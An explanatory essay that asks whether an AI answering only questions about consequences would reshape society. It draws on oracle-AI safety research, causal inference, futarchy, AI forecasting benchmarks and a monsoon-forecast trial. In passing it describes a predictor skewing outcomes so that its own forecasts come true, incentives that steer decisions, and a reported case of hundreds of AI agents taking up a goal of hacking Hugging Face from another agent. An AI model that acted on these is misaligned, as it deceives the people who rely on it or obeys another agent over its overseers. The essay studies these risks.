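# Would an AI that only answers questions about consequences still reshape society?

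## What is an oracle, and how does it differ from an agent?

In AI research, an oracle is an AI whose only output is answers to questions. It does not send emails, place orders, move machinery or otherwise act in the world itself. AI safety researchers have written about oracles since at least 2012, mainly in the hope of getting useful work out of a very capable system without giving it any power to intervene. They have mostly asked whether such a system would be safe to own. Passing every safety test would not settle whether an oracle would substantially change a society that consulted it every day.

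The route planner on a phone is an everyday example of an oracle. A driver types in a destination, the planner shows a route and an arrival time, and the driver follows the route or ignores it. A self-driving car with the same destination is an agent, a system that selects and carries out actions to bring about some outcome. The planner and the car may run the same route-finding calculation, but only the car also does the driving.

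Definitions of "agent" vary, but most involve pursuing a goal. *Math for AI safety* (2026) defines an agentic system as one that can operate independently in pursuit of a goal. *Validity Is What You Need* (2025) traces a similar idea through decades of AI research, and notes that in the most basic sense anything that does anything is an agent. That would include a route planner, because it displays something on a screen. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) comes close to this view. It describes an oracle in contact with a persistent world as an agent whose actions are pieces of text, but with less control over events and a narrower channel to them. This disagreement is partly about words. Here, an agent is a system that picks its outputs in order to bring something about, which an oracle need not do. People still disagree about whether a tool that searches widely enough becomes an agent anyway, and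 no definition settles that question.

The most important questions here are consequence queries, which ask what would follow if a stated person or body took a stated action. One example is "How long will my drive take if I leave at five and use the bridge?" A public example, from *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), is whether implementing some policy would decrease carbon emissions. In both cases the asker has already named the action. By contrast, "What is the best route?" requires a route planner to pick one route out of thousands by its own standard or its maker's. Real route planners mostly answer requests like that, so they decide more than an oracle restricted to consequence queries would.

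### Where the idea comes from

In 2012 Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, then all at Oxford, published *Thinking Inside the Box*, a paper on Oracle AI, which they defined as an AI that does not act in the world except by answering questions. They had in mind a system that might be far more intelligent than any person and have its own aims, and much of the paper is about how to confine it. Their definition specified the system's output but not its internal workings.

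Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, drew the distinction differently in an essay of the same year. He criticised the Singularity Institute, a research group that worried about dangerous AI, for what he thought was a failure to consider how most software works. He described an agent as software that calculates which action would maximise some quantity and then takes that action. A "tool AI", for which his example was Google Maps, does the same calculation but shows the user the best action, along with its likely results and other options that scored well.

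Bostrom set out a fuller scheme in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). Besides oracles, he described genies, which carry out a command and then wait for the next one, and sovereigns, which have an open-ended mandate to pursue broad and possibly very long-range objectives. A driverless taxi that takes a passenger to the airport and then parks is a small genie. A system with standing orders to keep a city's traffic moving, free to retime signals and close roads for years without asking, would be a modest sovereign. Bostrom treated tools separately, as software that does what its programmers built it to do and has no goals of its own. An oracle in his sense might have goals, as long as it only answers questions.

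The most developed recent proposal comes from Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist whose work on neural networks underlies much of present AI. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) argued for a non-agentic "Scientist AI" that explains observations and answers questions with probabilities. They foresaw using it to help human scientists, check the actions that AI agents propose, and help researchers build more capable AI safely. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) based the whole design on the distinction between honestly predicting what agents will do and what actions will lead to, and being an agent that issues predictions in order to influence what happens. Their approach also differs from the earlier oracle literature, which started from a finished superintelligence and tried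 to contain it. They want to train a system that is unlikely to develop preferences, by never rewarding it for what its answers bring about. That puts Scientist AI closer to Karnofsky's tool than to the confined and possibly scheming oracle of 2012.

Such a system outputs a probability. In an example from *The Case for Scientist AI*, published by LawZero, the nonprofit that Bengio founded to build the system, a user enters the statement that it will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030, and the predictor returns 0.05.

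### Three meanings of "it does not act"

People who call an oracle passive may mean any of three properties, and a system can have one without the others.

The simplest way an oracle might differ from an agent is by lacking the means to act. Fornasiere and colleagues call the set of actions open to a system its affordances. A scale can only display weights, while a language model with internet access can send emails, query databases and run code. They observe that a highly intelligent system with strong goals and no affordances cannot affect the world. But every oracle has one affordance, which is to give answers, and people read those answers to decide what to do.

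A system may also lack any preference about outcomes. Fornasiere and colleagues call a system goal-directed if it favours one state of its environment over another, all else being equal. A chess engine is goal-directed because it prefers winning to losing. A program that sorts cases into classes is not goal-directed if it is trained only to match its observations, but it becomes so if its designers arbitrarily give one class double weight. Even the aim of being accurate can become a preference about the world once a system can influence what it forecasts. LawZero gives the example of a footballer who plays for Brazil in the World Cup and also has to predict the result. He can make sure he is right by predicting a defeat and throwing the game.

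An oracle also has discretion over which answer to give whenever several would be acceptable. It has a great deal if it writes paragraphs, since it chooses which consequences to mention and in what order, and much less if it returns one number for a statement the user wrote. Some discretion remains even then, because announcing a forecast can affect the outcome, so more than one forecast may turn out correct. Fornasiere and colleagues suggest choosing among these forecasts without regard to the consequences of the choice, for instance by taking the prediction that commits the least about the future. This keeps the system's preferences out of the choice, but the choice can still have effects.

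A sponsored route planner shows that these properties can occur separately. Suppose its owner earns a fee whenever a driver passes certain petrol stations, and trains the planner to increase those fees. When two routes across town each take about 31 minutes, the planner shows the one that passes those stations. Its answer is true, and it can act only by giving answers, yet it has a preference about where cars go and enough discretion to satisfy it. If there were no fees and the planner broke ties by choosing whichever road came first in its database, it would have no such preference. It would still have the discretion, and its choice could send every driver who asked that morning past the same school.

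It helps to assume an oracle that is honest and has no goals, because any change it causes in society then can't be attributed to deception or bad motives. Bengio and colleagues define an honest predictor as one whose outputs depend on its prior assumptions, the form of its model and its data, but not on the effects of giving the answer. Such a predictor can still be wrong, because its data may be thin or its assumptions poor, but it doesn't slant its answers to bring about a result.

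### The argument

The case for thinking that it would do so has three premises.

1. The oracle's answers to consequence queries are accurate enough for people to believe them.
2. People who believe the answers change their decisions.
3. When enough decisions change, institutions change.
4. So an oracle reshapes society without acting.

Premise 1 makes two claims: that the oracle is accurate and that people believe it. Either can be true without the other, since plenty of readers believe horoscopes and patients sometimes reject a correct diagnosis. In the argument, the oracle affects society because people believe its answers. Accuracy matters mainly because people can check forecasts against events, and they would presumably stop listening eventually to an oracle that kept getting them wrong.

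Premise 2 is false in many cases, though it sounds almost obviously true. A belief changes a decision only if the person would otherwise have chosen differently. A finance minister who has settled on a tax cut and then learns that the oracle expects roughly what her own economists expect will still cut taxes. People also act against forecasts they fully accept, as many smokers do. So the premise holds only when the answer is news to someone who is still open to persuasion and free to choose.

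The argument depends most on premise 3, which is also the hardest to judge in advance. Changed decisions can cancel each other out. If a route planner sends some drivers off the motorway, and others notice it has emptied and switch to it, traffic may end up close to where it began. Changed decisions can also all push the same way, because everyone consulted the same system and got the same answer. Then the side streets fill, residents complain, and the council has to decide whether to close those streets. Which outcome is likelier depends on who asks, what they ask, and whether they see each other's answers.

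The conclusion is about causes. It compares a society that has the oracle with the same society without it. If the two come to differ greatly because of the answers, then the oracle made the difference, even if a council voted for the changes and a minister signed the orders. A critic could grant all three premises and still reject the conclusion because people did the reshaping. That seems right about blame, at least for an oracle that wants nothing, but it doesn't change what caused the difference. A reader who accepts the view in *From AGI to ASI* that text is a kind of action will want to remove "without acting" from the conclusion, but the claim about society would still hold.

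### What counts as reshaping

"Reshaping" society here means changing its policies, who holds power, or how it makes decisions. Suppose a city council asks an oracle what would happen to traffic if it charged drivers to enter the centre. The oracle gives a probability of 85 per cent that traffic would fall by at least a tenth, and the council, which had been about to drop the idea, adopts it. The oracle has led to a different policy. If only the mayor's office has access to the oracle, and councillors who cannot check the mayor's figures stop winning arguments against her, the mayor has gained power without any change in the law. If the council gives up public hearings on road schemes after some years, and argues instead about which questions to put to the oracle, its way of deciding has changed, even if it builds the same roads it would have built before.

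Society is reshaped when changes in policies, in who holds power or in how people make decisions spread across many institutions and last, so a single road charge in one city would not count.

None of this means that the oracle controls society. For it to do so, outcomes would have to follow an aim of the oracle's and change when that aim changed, but an oracle that wants nothing has no aim. Weather forecasts affect when farmers harvest and when ships leave port, but they don't control farming or shipping.

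Reshaping society is also different from causing a catastrophe, and it could well be an improvement. This distinction matters when reading the safety research. The main theorem of Bengio and colleagues in 2026 shows that, under stated assumptions, training is unlikely to produce a "dangerous" predictor, meaning one that would cause a specified harmful event with a probability above a set threshold, even behind a filter that withholds risky answers. They exclude deliberate misuse of an honest predictor, and they note that their guarantees do not prevent anyone from building the predictor into an agent. A society could change a great deal without any of the specified harms occurring. Designers could count some kinds of social influence as harms, and in their 2025 paper, Bengio and colleagues proposed withholding a prediction that would sway an election. But such a filter catches only the effects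 that someone named beforehand, and designers probably wouldn't name the slow decline of public hearings.

### Oracles and agents in late 2026

The industry is mostly building agents. Early in 2025, Bengio and colleagues described the leading companies' turn to generalist agents, and by that October "agentic AI" had entered mainstream industrial vocabulary, according to *Validity Is What You Need*. *From AGI to ASI* attributes the trend to economic and practical pressure to reduce human oversight of each step. *Math for AI safety* recounts an alarming case from July 2026, in which hundreds of AI agents took up the goal of hacking Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, after getting it from another AI agent rather than a person.

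People also use these models to get answers. OpenAI's *Astra for Law leads in legal intelligence*, from November 2026, describes a version of GPT-6.2 Astra that can search a large index of legal sources. OpenAI has instructed it to research a lawyer's question, judge which sources carry the most weight and draft a reply. On one benchmark of legal research, 53.8 per cent of its answers passed every check. Less than two months earlier, the figure was about 46 per cent. A lawyer who uses it this way has something like an oracle for a single profession. OpenAI also reports how the system performs on whole legal assignments, so one product already both answers questions and does the work.

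LawZero is the clearest attempt to build a pure predictor. Bengio launched it in Montreal in June 2025 with philanthropic money, and in September 2026 Canada and Germany announced up to 300 million Canadian dollars for it. LawZero (2026) plans to spend the money on researchers, computing power and an office in Berlin. So far it has published mostly arguments. Its safety theorem of July 2026 depends on a step that sorts raw text into established facts and mere claims, and Bengio and colleagues specify what that step must achieve but don't give a finished algorithm. LawZero writes that the assumptions behind the proposal would benefit from empirical stress-testing. In late November 2026 its research page listed no working predictor. It listed three papers, including an experiment on whether existing language models can detect disturbances to their own internal activity.

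According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, and Scientist AI will first be used as a guardrail. It will estimate the probability that an action proposed by another AI system would cause harm, and block the action if the risk is too high. Estimating that probability means answering a consequence query, but software asks the question and applies the answer. The predictor alone would still be an oracle, but the predictor and the blocking program together would be a system that acts. An answer could then take effect without anyone reading it, whereas premise 2 requires people to believe it.

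## How accurately can the consequences of an action be predicted?

Premise 1 depends on how good an oracle's answers can be. AI systems now forecast ordinary events about as well as the best human forecasters. But most of the evidence for this comes from questions like who will win an election or what oil will cost in September, where the forecaster gives a probability that can be checked once the outcome is known. Questions about the consequences of an action are harder to answer and much harder to check.

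Suppose the city that was thinking of charging drivers also asks about buying more buses instead. The oracle again gives the charge an 85 per cent chance of cutting traffic by a tenth, and gives the buses a 30 per cent chance. The city brings in the charge and traffic falls, as the oracle thought likely. The prediction about the buses can't be checked, because they never ran. Even the prediction about the charge is only partly tested, because the council wanted to know what difference the charge would make, and it can't observe whether traffic would have fallen that year anyway.

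Two oracles could therefore agree about every action that people take, and earn identical scores, while disagreeing completely about the actions that people reject. The mistakes that go undetected also tend to be pessimistic ones. When an oracle is too optimistic about a plan, somebody tends to try it and discover the mistake, but when it is too pessimistic, nobody tries the plan and the mistake can last indefinitely. A government could follow such an oracle for decades, see most of its forecasts come true, and keep avoiding a policy that would have worked.

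An answer can also change the outcome it describes. In *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, Heitzig (2026) regards this effect as the point of consulting an oracle. The problems above would arise even without it.

### Recessions and stimulus

Most of the records an oracle could learn from describe actions that people took for a reason, and the reason often affects the outcome as well. Take an invented country where warning signs of recession appear half the time. When they appear, the government applies stimulus (extra spending or tax cuts meant to prop up demand) in 80 per cent of cases. When they don't, it applies stimulus in 20 per cent. Over 1,000 quarters, the record looks like this:

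| Warning signs? | Stimulus? | Quarters | Recessions | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 400 | 160 | 40% |
| Yes | No | 100 | 60 | 60% |
| No | Yes | 100 | 10 | 10% |
| No | No | 400 | 80 | 20% |

Stimulus lowers the risk of recession both when there are warning signs and when there are none. Yet recession follows 170 of the 500 quarters with stimulus (34 per cent) and 140 of the 500 without it (28 per cent), because the government uses stimulus mainly when a recession is already more likely. Someone who looked only at those totals would wrongly conclude that stimulus does harm.

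The 34 per cent is a conditional probability, the frequency of recession in the cases where the government happened to choose stimulus. A minister who asks what would happen if she applied stimulus needs the interventional probability, which is the risk if someone imposed stimulus whatever the signs. The computer scientist Judea Pearl writes this with a "do", as P(recession | do(stimulus)). Both numbers are averages of the same two risks, but with different weights:

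- P(recession | stimulus) = 0.8 × 40% + 0.2 × 10% = 34%
- P(recession | do(stimulus)) = 0.5 × 40% + 0.5 × 10% = 25%

The first line uses weights of 0.8 and 0.2 because four in five stimulus quarters had warning signs. The second uses equal weights because half of all quarters have them. For a government that never applied stimulus, the same calculation gives 0.5 × 60% + 0.5 × 20% = 40%. Applying stimulus every quarter would therefore cut the risk from 40 to 25 per cent, even though the raw record shows a higher risk with stimulus (34 per cent) than without it (28 per cent).

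The correction works here because somebody recorded the warning signs, and because nothing else affects both the government's choice and the economy. Real governments also react to things that never enter a dataset, such as a worried phone call from the head of a bank. More data of the same kind wouldn't help, since even a million quarters would only estimate the same 34 per cent more precisely. An honest oracle in that position should give a cautious answer. The safety argument made by Bengio and colleagues excludes harms from honest mistakes caused by a lack of data.

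One suggestion is to ask an AI for many conditional forecasts and compare them. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports the idea from conversations at the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people and machines predict events. Ten yes-or-no background facts make 1,024 combinations, which would exhaust a human panel but take an AI only some extra computing. If the forecast risk is lower with stimulus than without it in every combination, that comes close to showing that stimulus reduces the risk. At least one company already tries something like this, but there are no studies of how well it works. The method can fail if the list of facts omits an important one or includes the wrong one. For example, stimulus works by raising consumer spending, so comparing only cases with the same spending afterward would hide most of its effect.

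### Markets that choose policies

Decision markets have the same fault. In these markets, people bet on how things will turn out under each of several policies, and the market refunds bets on any policy that isn't adopted. The economist Robin Hanson proposed a form of government, futarchy, in which voters decide what counts as success and the policy with the best market price becomes law.

In the invented country, one contract might pay a dollar if there is no recession and refund the buyer if the government doesn't apply stimulus. Traders who know the government's habits should pay about 66 cents for it. The matching contract for no stimulus is worth about 72 cents. A government that chose the policy with the higher price would stop using stimulus, and its risk of recession would rise to 40 per cent.

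The pseudonymous writer Anders_H made this argument in 2015 in *Prediction Markets are Confounded*, which describes an imaginary society that adopts futarchy and makes the wrong choice as a result. Ten years later, the blogger Dynomight repeated it in *Futarchy's fundamental flaw*, using vitamin D as an example. People with high vitamin D die less often, but they also tend to be richer and thinner and to exercise more. So a bet that a random person will die should cost less if it only counts when that person has high vitamin D, even if the vitamin has no effect.

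The refunds can still bias these prices when the market price determines the decision. Such a rule might otherwise remove the bias, because the government would no longer follow its old habit of using stimulus when warning signs appear. Suppose a city must choose between plan A, which everyone agrees has a 60 per cent chance of success, and plan B, whose chance is equally likely to be 90 or 10 per cent, making it 50 per cent overall. There is an 80 per cent chance that engineers will publish a report before the decision, revealing which of the two figures is right.

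If the report is bad, the city drops B and the market refunds everyone who bet on it, so traders only need to consider the cases where B goes ahead. There is a 40 per cent chance of a good report, which gives B a 90 per cent chance of success, and a 20 per cent chance of no report, which leaves B with a 50 per cent chance. Across those cases B succeeds about 77 per cent of the time, so a fair price for the contract is 77 cents. If the deadline arrives without a report and the city acts on the standing prices, it picks B at 77 cents over A at 60 cents. It then has a 50 per cent chance of success, when choosing A would have given it 60 per cent.

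The city would avoid this mistake if traders had time to revise their bids once they knew that no report was coming. This is roughly why Hanson considers the problem small. The bias comes from information that affects the decision without first affecting the price, and a careful organiser can limit this. In *Futarchy's Minor Flaw* (2025), his reply to Dynomight on Overcoming Bias, he added that prices conditional on random decisions also solve the problem. If the city chooses between the plans by lot, no hidden factor can influence both its choice and the result, just as in a randomised medical trial.

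Random choice also fixes a problem with forecasters' incentives. Suppose the city adopts whichever plan has the higher forecast, and pays an expert more when her forecast for that plan has a smaller squared error. She believes that plan C has a 60 per cent chance of success and plan D a 10 per cent chance. If she reports this honestly, the city adopts C, and her expected squared error is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. If she says that C has no chance, the city adopts D, and her expected error falls to 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, because D's failure is easy to predict. She therefore earns more by steering the city towards a plan she expects to fail. Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm proved in *Decision Rules and Decision Markets* (2010) that ordinary scoring methods have this weakness whenever the decision-maker takes the action with the best forecast. An oracle that wants nothing wouldn't exploit it, but developers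 who trained a system on such scores would be rewarding it for doing so.

Yiling Chen, Ian Kash and colleagues (2011) showed in *Decision Markets with Good Incentives* how to remove the expert's incentive to steer the decision. The decision-maker has to give every available action some chance of being taken, and divide the expert's payment by the chance it gave the action that is taken. If an action with a 1-in-20 chance is taken, the expert's payment is multiplied by 20, so on average her forecast for that action affects her payment as much as if the action were certain. They also showed that the smaller the chance the decision-maker gives to unattractive actions, the more money it could lose in the worst case.

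Even without those payments, the remedy would lower the city's average success rate by 2.5 percentage points if one decision in 20 went to plan D. A council might well accept that for bus routes, but few governments would start a war or halt a vaccination campaign by lottery. At the same rate, a government that made one stimulus decision a year would wait about 20 years, on average, for a random one.

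Critics have since raised other objections to futarchy. *Futarchy is parasitic on what it tries to govern* argues that prediction markets earned their reputation by forecasting events they don't affect, whereas a decision market affects the outcome people are betting on. *Futarchy is insecure without a trusted gatekeeper* examines versions that choose proposals by their expected effect on the price of a digital asset. It describes ways for a proposer to push up the price attached to approval without adding matching value, and concludes that a robust system still needs people to check proposals. The statistical point that prices can mislead, and that randomising fixes them, seems right to me. But these arguments don't settle how often prices would mislead in practice, which is an empirical question.

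### How well AI systems forecast now

The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, a continuously updated test on real future events. It compares AI systems with superforecasters, people who have shown exceptional accuracy over many questions. Its questions come from prediction markets and from databases, such as economic time series. According to Epoch AI, ForecastBench scores are adjusted for question difficulty, with 100 per cent for a perfect forecast and 50 per cent for an uninformed guess.

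In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that the best system, from the company Cassi AI, was statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters (p = 0.41), as were systems from xAI and Google DeepMind. Cassi's system was also the first AI model to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast on the market questions, which often call for judgement about one-off events.

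The human forecasts in this comparison date from 2024. In *Not So Fast*, Good Judgment objects that the institute is comparing improving machines with a single, old set of human forecasts. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, so it has an interest in the result, but the institute acknowledges the same weakness and planned a new human round for autumn 2026. In *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* (2026), Good Judgment adds that the superforecasters had to answer many questions under severe time limits, and that the humans and machines answered different questions.

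For market questions, ForecastBench gives forecasters the current market price, so a system can do well by copying it. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, checked the 527 forecasters that ForecastBench had tested by 11 August. Of those with enough resolved market questions, 442 scored worse than the price they had received, and none beat it after a correction for the number of tests. This matters for an oracle because most questions about consequences have no market price to copy.

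Metaculus, a forecasting website, runs a more direct comparison. *FutureEval Spring Results* describes a tournament from January to April 2026 in which 173 bots forecast 297 questions that Metaculus later scored. Ten professional forecasters answered 99 of the same questions, and Metaculus hid their forecasts from the bots. Metaculus picked a team of ten bots based on their results on the other questions, so that luck on the shared ones couldn't affect the selection. On a yes-or-no question that resolves yes, the bots' score is 100 times the natural logarithm of the ratio of their probability to the professionals', so a score of zero is a tie.

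In the second quarter of 2025 the bots scored −20.03 against the professionals, which means that where the professionals gave a 50 per cent probability to what later happened, the bots typically gave about 41 per cent. In spring 2026 the bots scored −1.25 (95 per cent confidence interval −4.87 to 2.37). *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the gap had almost gone by summer, with a score of −0.26 (p = 0.935). Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot.

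On 5 September 2026 an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, and other AIs came second and fifth. The questions included the price of Brent crude and the spread of a hantavirus outbreak. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that Jeffrey Liang spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on the winning bot. The human entrants weren't necessarily the best in the world, and the contest covered only four months. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with one of the competing AI companies, compares such tournament successes to exhibition matches.

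All these tests used events that hadn't happened yet. Some earlier claims that AI had matched superforecasters relied on old questions, and *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026) casts doubt on them because the answers may have been in the model's training data or search results. The newer results avoid that problem, and together they are good evidence that AI predicts ordinary questions a few months ahead about as well as expert humans, at a far lower price. A forecast from human superforecasters can cost more than $10,000 and take a week, while one from the company FutureSearch takes ten minutes and costs a few dollars.

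### Questions that begin with "if"

There is much less evidence about consequence queries. Around 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on conditional questions, such as how an election result would affect the chances of a stock market crash, and found that the systems did significantly worse on these than on ordinary questions. The experts who spoke to Astral Codex Ten in 2026 expected gradual improvement, and thought AI was still behind top superforecasters on such questions. The answers are also only conditional probabilities, so a system could get them all right and still give the minister 34 per cent.

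The institute is testing causal forecasts with Freeciv, a free version of the strategy game Civilization. Researchers can save a game, change only one thing, and play on from the same point as often as they like. This is like seeing what happens both with and without the charge on drivers. The real world is harder to forecast than a game, but the results should at least show how much accuracy a system loses when it has to predict the effect of a change rather than just what will happen.

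Randomised experiments on people offer another test, because they measure interventional probabilities directly. *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models* (Luke Hewitt, Ashwini Ashokkumar and colleagues, 2024) compares GPT-4's predictions with the results of 70 survey experiments on representative samples of Americans, with 476 measured effects and 105,165 participants. GPT-4 simulated how such people would respond to each version of the survey. The simulated effects had a correlation of 0.85 with the real ones, which equalled or beat that of human forecasters. The correlation was 0.90 for unpublished studies, whose results couldn't have been in the model's training data.

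That is impressive for a model now several generations old, but the experiments were small in scope. Typically, a participant read a short message and answered questions straight afterwards. GPT-4 also tended to overstate the size of the effects, so it was better at ranking messages than at estimating how much good each would do. Such predictions would help someone choose between two leaflets, but a finance minister would learn little from them about a tax cut, whose effects depend on how firms, banks and voters respond to one another over several years.

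### Where prediction runs out

Some outcomes have been hard to predict even with a great deal of data. *Measuring the Predictability of Life Outcomes with a Scientific Mass Collaboration* (Matthew Salganik, Ian Lundberg and colleagues, 2020) describes the Fragile Families Challenge, in which 160 teams tried to predict how children and their families would be doing when the child was 15. The teams had thousands of variables on more than 4,000 families, gathered between the child's birth and age 9. The organisers gave them the outcomes for some families and held back the rest for scoring.

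On a scale where 0 is no better than guessing the average and 1 is perfect, the best entries reached only about 0.2 for the child's school grades and the family's material hardship. For the other four outcomes, which included eviction and a parent's layoff, they reached about 0.05. A simple model with four variables did almost as well. Better predictions may be possible, because the teams worked before modern language models existed and a few thousand families isn't much data for so many variables. But some events that affected the outcomes hadn't happened yet when the child was nine, so nobody could have found them in the files.

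Average outcomes are easier to predict than individual ones, and many public decisions require only the average. An oracle that can't predict whether one family will face eviction may still be able to predict that a rent subsidy would reduce evictions across 10,000 families, because much of the luck in individual lives evens out.

Chaotic systems limit prediction in a different way, because small differences in their starting conditions grow into large ones. In 1961 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz restarted a computer simulation of weather from the rounded value 0.506 instead of the original 0.506127, and the simulated weather gradually became completely different. The Hindustan Times article notes that real forecasts become random about 15 days out for this reason. Better computers can't do much about it when nobody can measure the starting conditions precisely enough. Long-run averages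 can still be predictable, which is why someone can be confident in March that July will be warmer without knowing whether it will rain on July 12th.

Other outcomes depend on discoveries that nobody has made. In *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), the philosopher Karl Popper argued that no one can predict the course of history, because it depends strongly on the growth of knowledge, which no one can predict by rational methods. He reasoned that anyone who knew tomorrow's discovery today would already have made it. His argument doesn't rule out all forecasting, because a person can expect a cheaper battery by 2035 without knowing how to build one. But it does apply to the question of what a carbon tax would do by 2060, because the answer depends on which technologies exist by then and what they cost.

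Progress in AI has itself been hard to predict. According to Astral Codex Ten, leading human and AI forecasters have underestimated it every year. In the summer of 2026, it reports, they gave AI only a 5 per cent chance of solving a Millennium Problem (one of a handful of famous unsolved questions in mathematics) that year. Some experts count these errors as one large miss, because AI abilities rise together. Others suspect that the usual method of starting from how often similar things have happened before works badly in this field.

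Nobody knows how much better forecasts of ordinary events can get. Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* discusses a 2010 study, co-written by Daniel Reeves, which found that prediction markets beat simple statistical models by only 3 per cent for sports and 6 per cent for film takings. Reeves thinks the best forecasts may already be close to the limit. The counterargument is that leagues deliberately keep matches even, which makes improvement unusually hard to show in sport, and that even the 3 per cent gain was half as large as the gain from knowing the two teams' records. The essay gives about a 70 per cent chance that AI will forecast much better than the best humans.

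### Which consequence queries are within reach

An oracle is most likely to predict an action's effects accurately when many people or cities have already taken that action, ideally some of them at random, and its average effect can be measured within months. Two examples are sending reminder letters to get more people to pay their tax on time and charging drivers to reduce traffic. Stockholm charged drivers for seven months in 2006, stopped, and started again in 2007, and traffic fell, rose and fell again. Records like these give an oracle something close to a direct comparison of traffic with and without the charge.

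The effects of national policies such as stimulus are harder to predict. Many countries have tried them, but for their own reasons and in different circumstances. An oracle might well give a finance minister a better probability than her own economists could, but she would have trouble confirming this because she would see only one outcome, from the one option she chose.

An oracle seems able to give only rough probabilities when asked about one person's life years from now or a whole society decades ahead. A more capable oracle might overcome some of these limits, particularly if it could make the missing discoveries itself, but it still couldn't observe the consequences of an action that nobody takes.

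People may trust an oracle even on questions where its predictions are less accurate. A ministry that has seen it correctly answer hundreds of questions about letters and road charges will probably also believe it about a once-in-a-generation reform. If the oracle wrongly advises against the reform, the ministry may never find out.

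## How much do accurate predictions change what people decide?

Accurate predictions can change decisions a lot, but mostly for people who expected something else and still have time to change their plans. Field experiments with farmers and business owners also show that people don't always use information well. This matters for premise 2 because a decision can change for the worse.

### What an answer is worth

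Economists measure the usefulness of an answer by its value of information. This is the expected payoff of the best choice made after the answer, minus the expected payoff of the best choice made without it. If a stands for an action and s for the answer, the formula is:

Value of information = E[max_a E(payoff | a, s)] − max_a E(payoff | a)

Here E means the average over everything that might happen, and max_a means picking the action with the highest expected payoff. Before the minus sign, the person picks an action separately for each possible answer, while after it she has to pick the same action for all of them.

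Suppose a farmer can plant crop A, which pays 100 in a wet year and nothing in a dry one, or crop B, which pays 40 either way. Wet and dry years are equally likely. Without a forecast she plants A, because it pays 50 on average. With a perfect forecast she plants A before wet years and B before dry ones, and averages 70. The forecast is worth 20 a year to her, and it changes what she plants in half of all years.

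An answer matters only when it can change a choice, so the whole gain comes from the dry years. The forecast is just as accurate in wet years, but she would have planted A then anyway. If she could also plant a crop C that paid 110 in wet years and 50 in dry ones, she would plant it every year, and even a perfect forecast would be worth nothing to her.

An imperfect forecast can be useful, but only if it is accurate enough to change the farmer's plan. Suppose it is right with probability q, in wet and dry years alike. After a forecast of dry weather, A still has a 1 − q chance of paying 100. Switching to B makes sense only if 100 × (1 − q) is less than 40, so q must be above 60 per cent. The farmer could make money by betting at even odds on a forecast that is right 58 per cent of the time, but should ignore it when choosing between A and B. Above 60 per cent, the forecast is worth 50q −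 30 a year, or 10 if it is right 80 per cent of the time.

Free information never leaves a person worse off on average if they understand how accurate it is, though it can sometimes leave a whole group worse off.

The value of an answer is a poor guide to how much behaviour it changes. When two routes take 31 and 32 minutes, a route planner that shows which is faster saves each driver only a minute, but it can move thousands of cars from one street to another. A correct diagnosis can save a patient's life while changing only one course of treatment. Whether an oracle would reshape society depends more on how many choices it changes, and in which direction, than on how much each person gains.

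### Monsoon forecasts in India

Indian farmers must make many of their planting decisions before they know when the monsoon will arrive. They are good subjects for testing premise 2 because their beliefs don't affect when the rain comes. In experiments where an AI predicts the participant's own choice, the participant's belief in the prediction can change whether it comes true.

Burlig, Jina and colleagues (2025), in *Beliefs, forecasts, and investments*, describe a randomised trial with about 1,240 households in 250 villages in Telangana. For the 2022 season, they offered farmers in 100 villages a forecast of when the monsoon would start, farmers in 50 villages insurance against a late monsoon, and farmers in the other 100 neither. A climate institute in Potsdam issued the forecast more than a month before the rain. The researchers told farmers that the method had been right to within a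 week in 37 of the past 50 years, including all of the last ten.

To find out what farmers already believed, the researchers gave each one ten beans to spread across the two-week periods in which the monsoon might start. Some farmers expected it up to four weeks earlier than others. An early monsoon is better for crops, and among farmers who got no forecast, those who expected the monsoon to come early invested more.

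The forecast that year correctly predicted an average start. This was bad news for the third of farmers who had expected the earliest start and good news for the third who had expected the latest. The table compares farmers in the forecast villages with farmers in the control villages who had similar expectations.

| Farmer had expected | The forecast was | Land cultivated | Spending on seed, labour and other inputs |
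|---|---|---|---|
| An early monsoon | Worse than expected | −22% | −9% |
| An average monsoon | As expected | −3% | −4% |
| A late monsoon | Better than expected | +21% | +31% |

The 22 per cent fall in land and the 31 per cent rise in spending are statistically significant, but the 21 per cent rise in land narrowly misses the usual threshold (p = 0.061). The other three figures could easily be due to chance. Farmers who had expected a late monsoon were also 17 percentage points more likely to plant a cash crop such as cotton.

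The average amount of land the farmers cultivated hardly changed, because some farmers' increases offset others' decreases. An official who looked only at the total might have concluded that nobody had used the forecast. An oracle could likewise change a large share of the decisions in a country while barely changing its national statistics.

These changes followed from a fairly small shift in beliefs. After the forecast, farmers in the control villages were wrong about the start of the monsoon by about ten days on average, compared with about seven days in the forecast villages. Farmers in the forecast villages had moved part of the way towards the forecast, which is sensible given that it had missed in about a quarter of past years.

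Burlig and colleagues found no clear gain in farm profits from the forecast for any group, and profits may have fallen among farmers who planted less. Floods, which the forecast didn't cover, hit many of the villages in July, and farmers who had just spent more on their fields may have had more to lose. Food consumption per person did rise by 7 per cent across all the farmers offered the forecast (p = 0.040).

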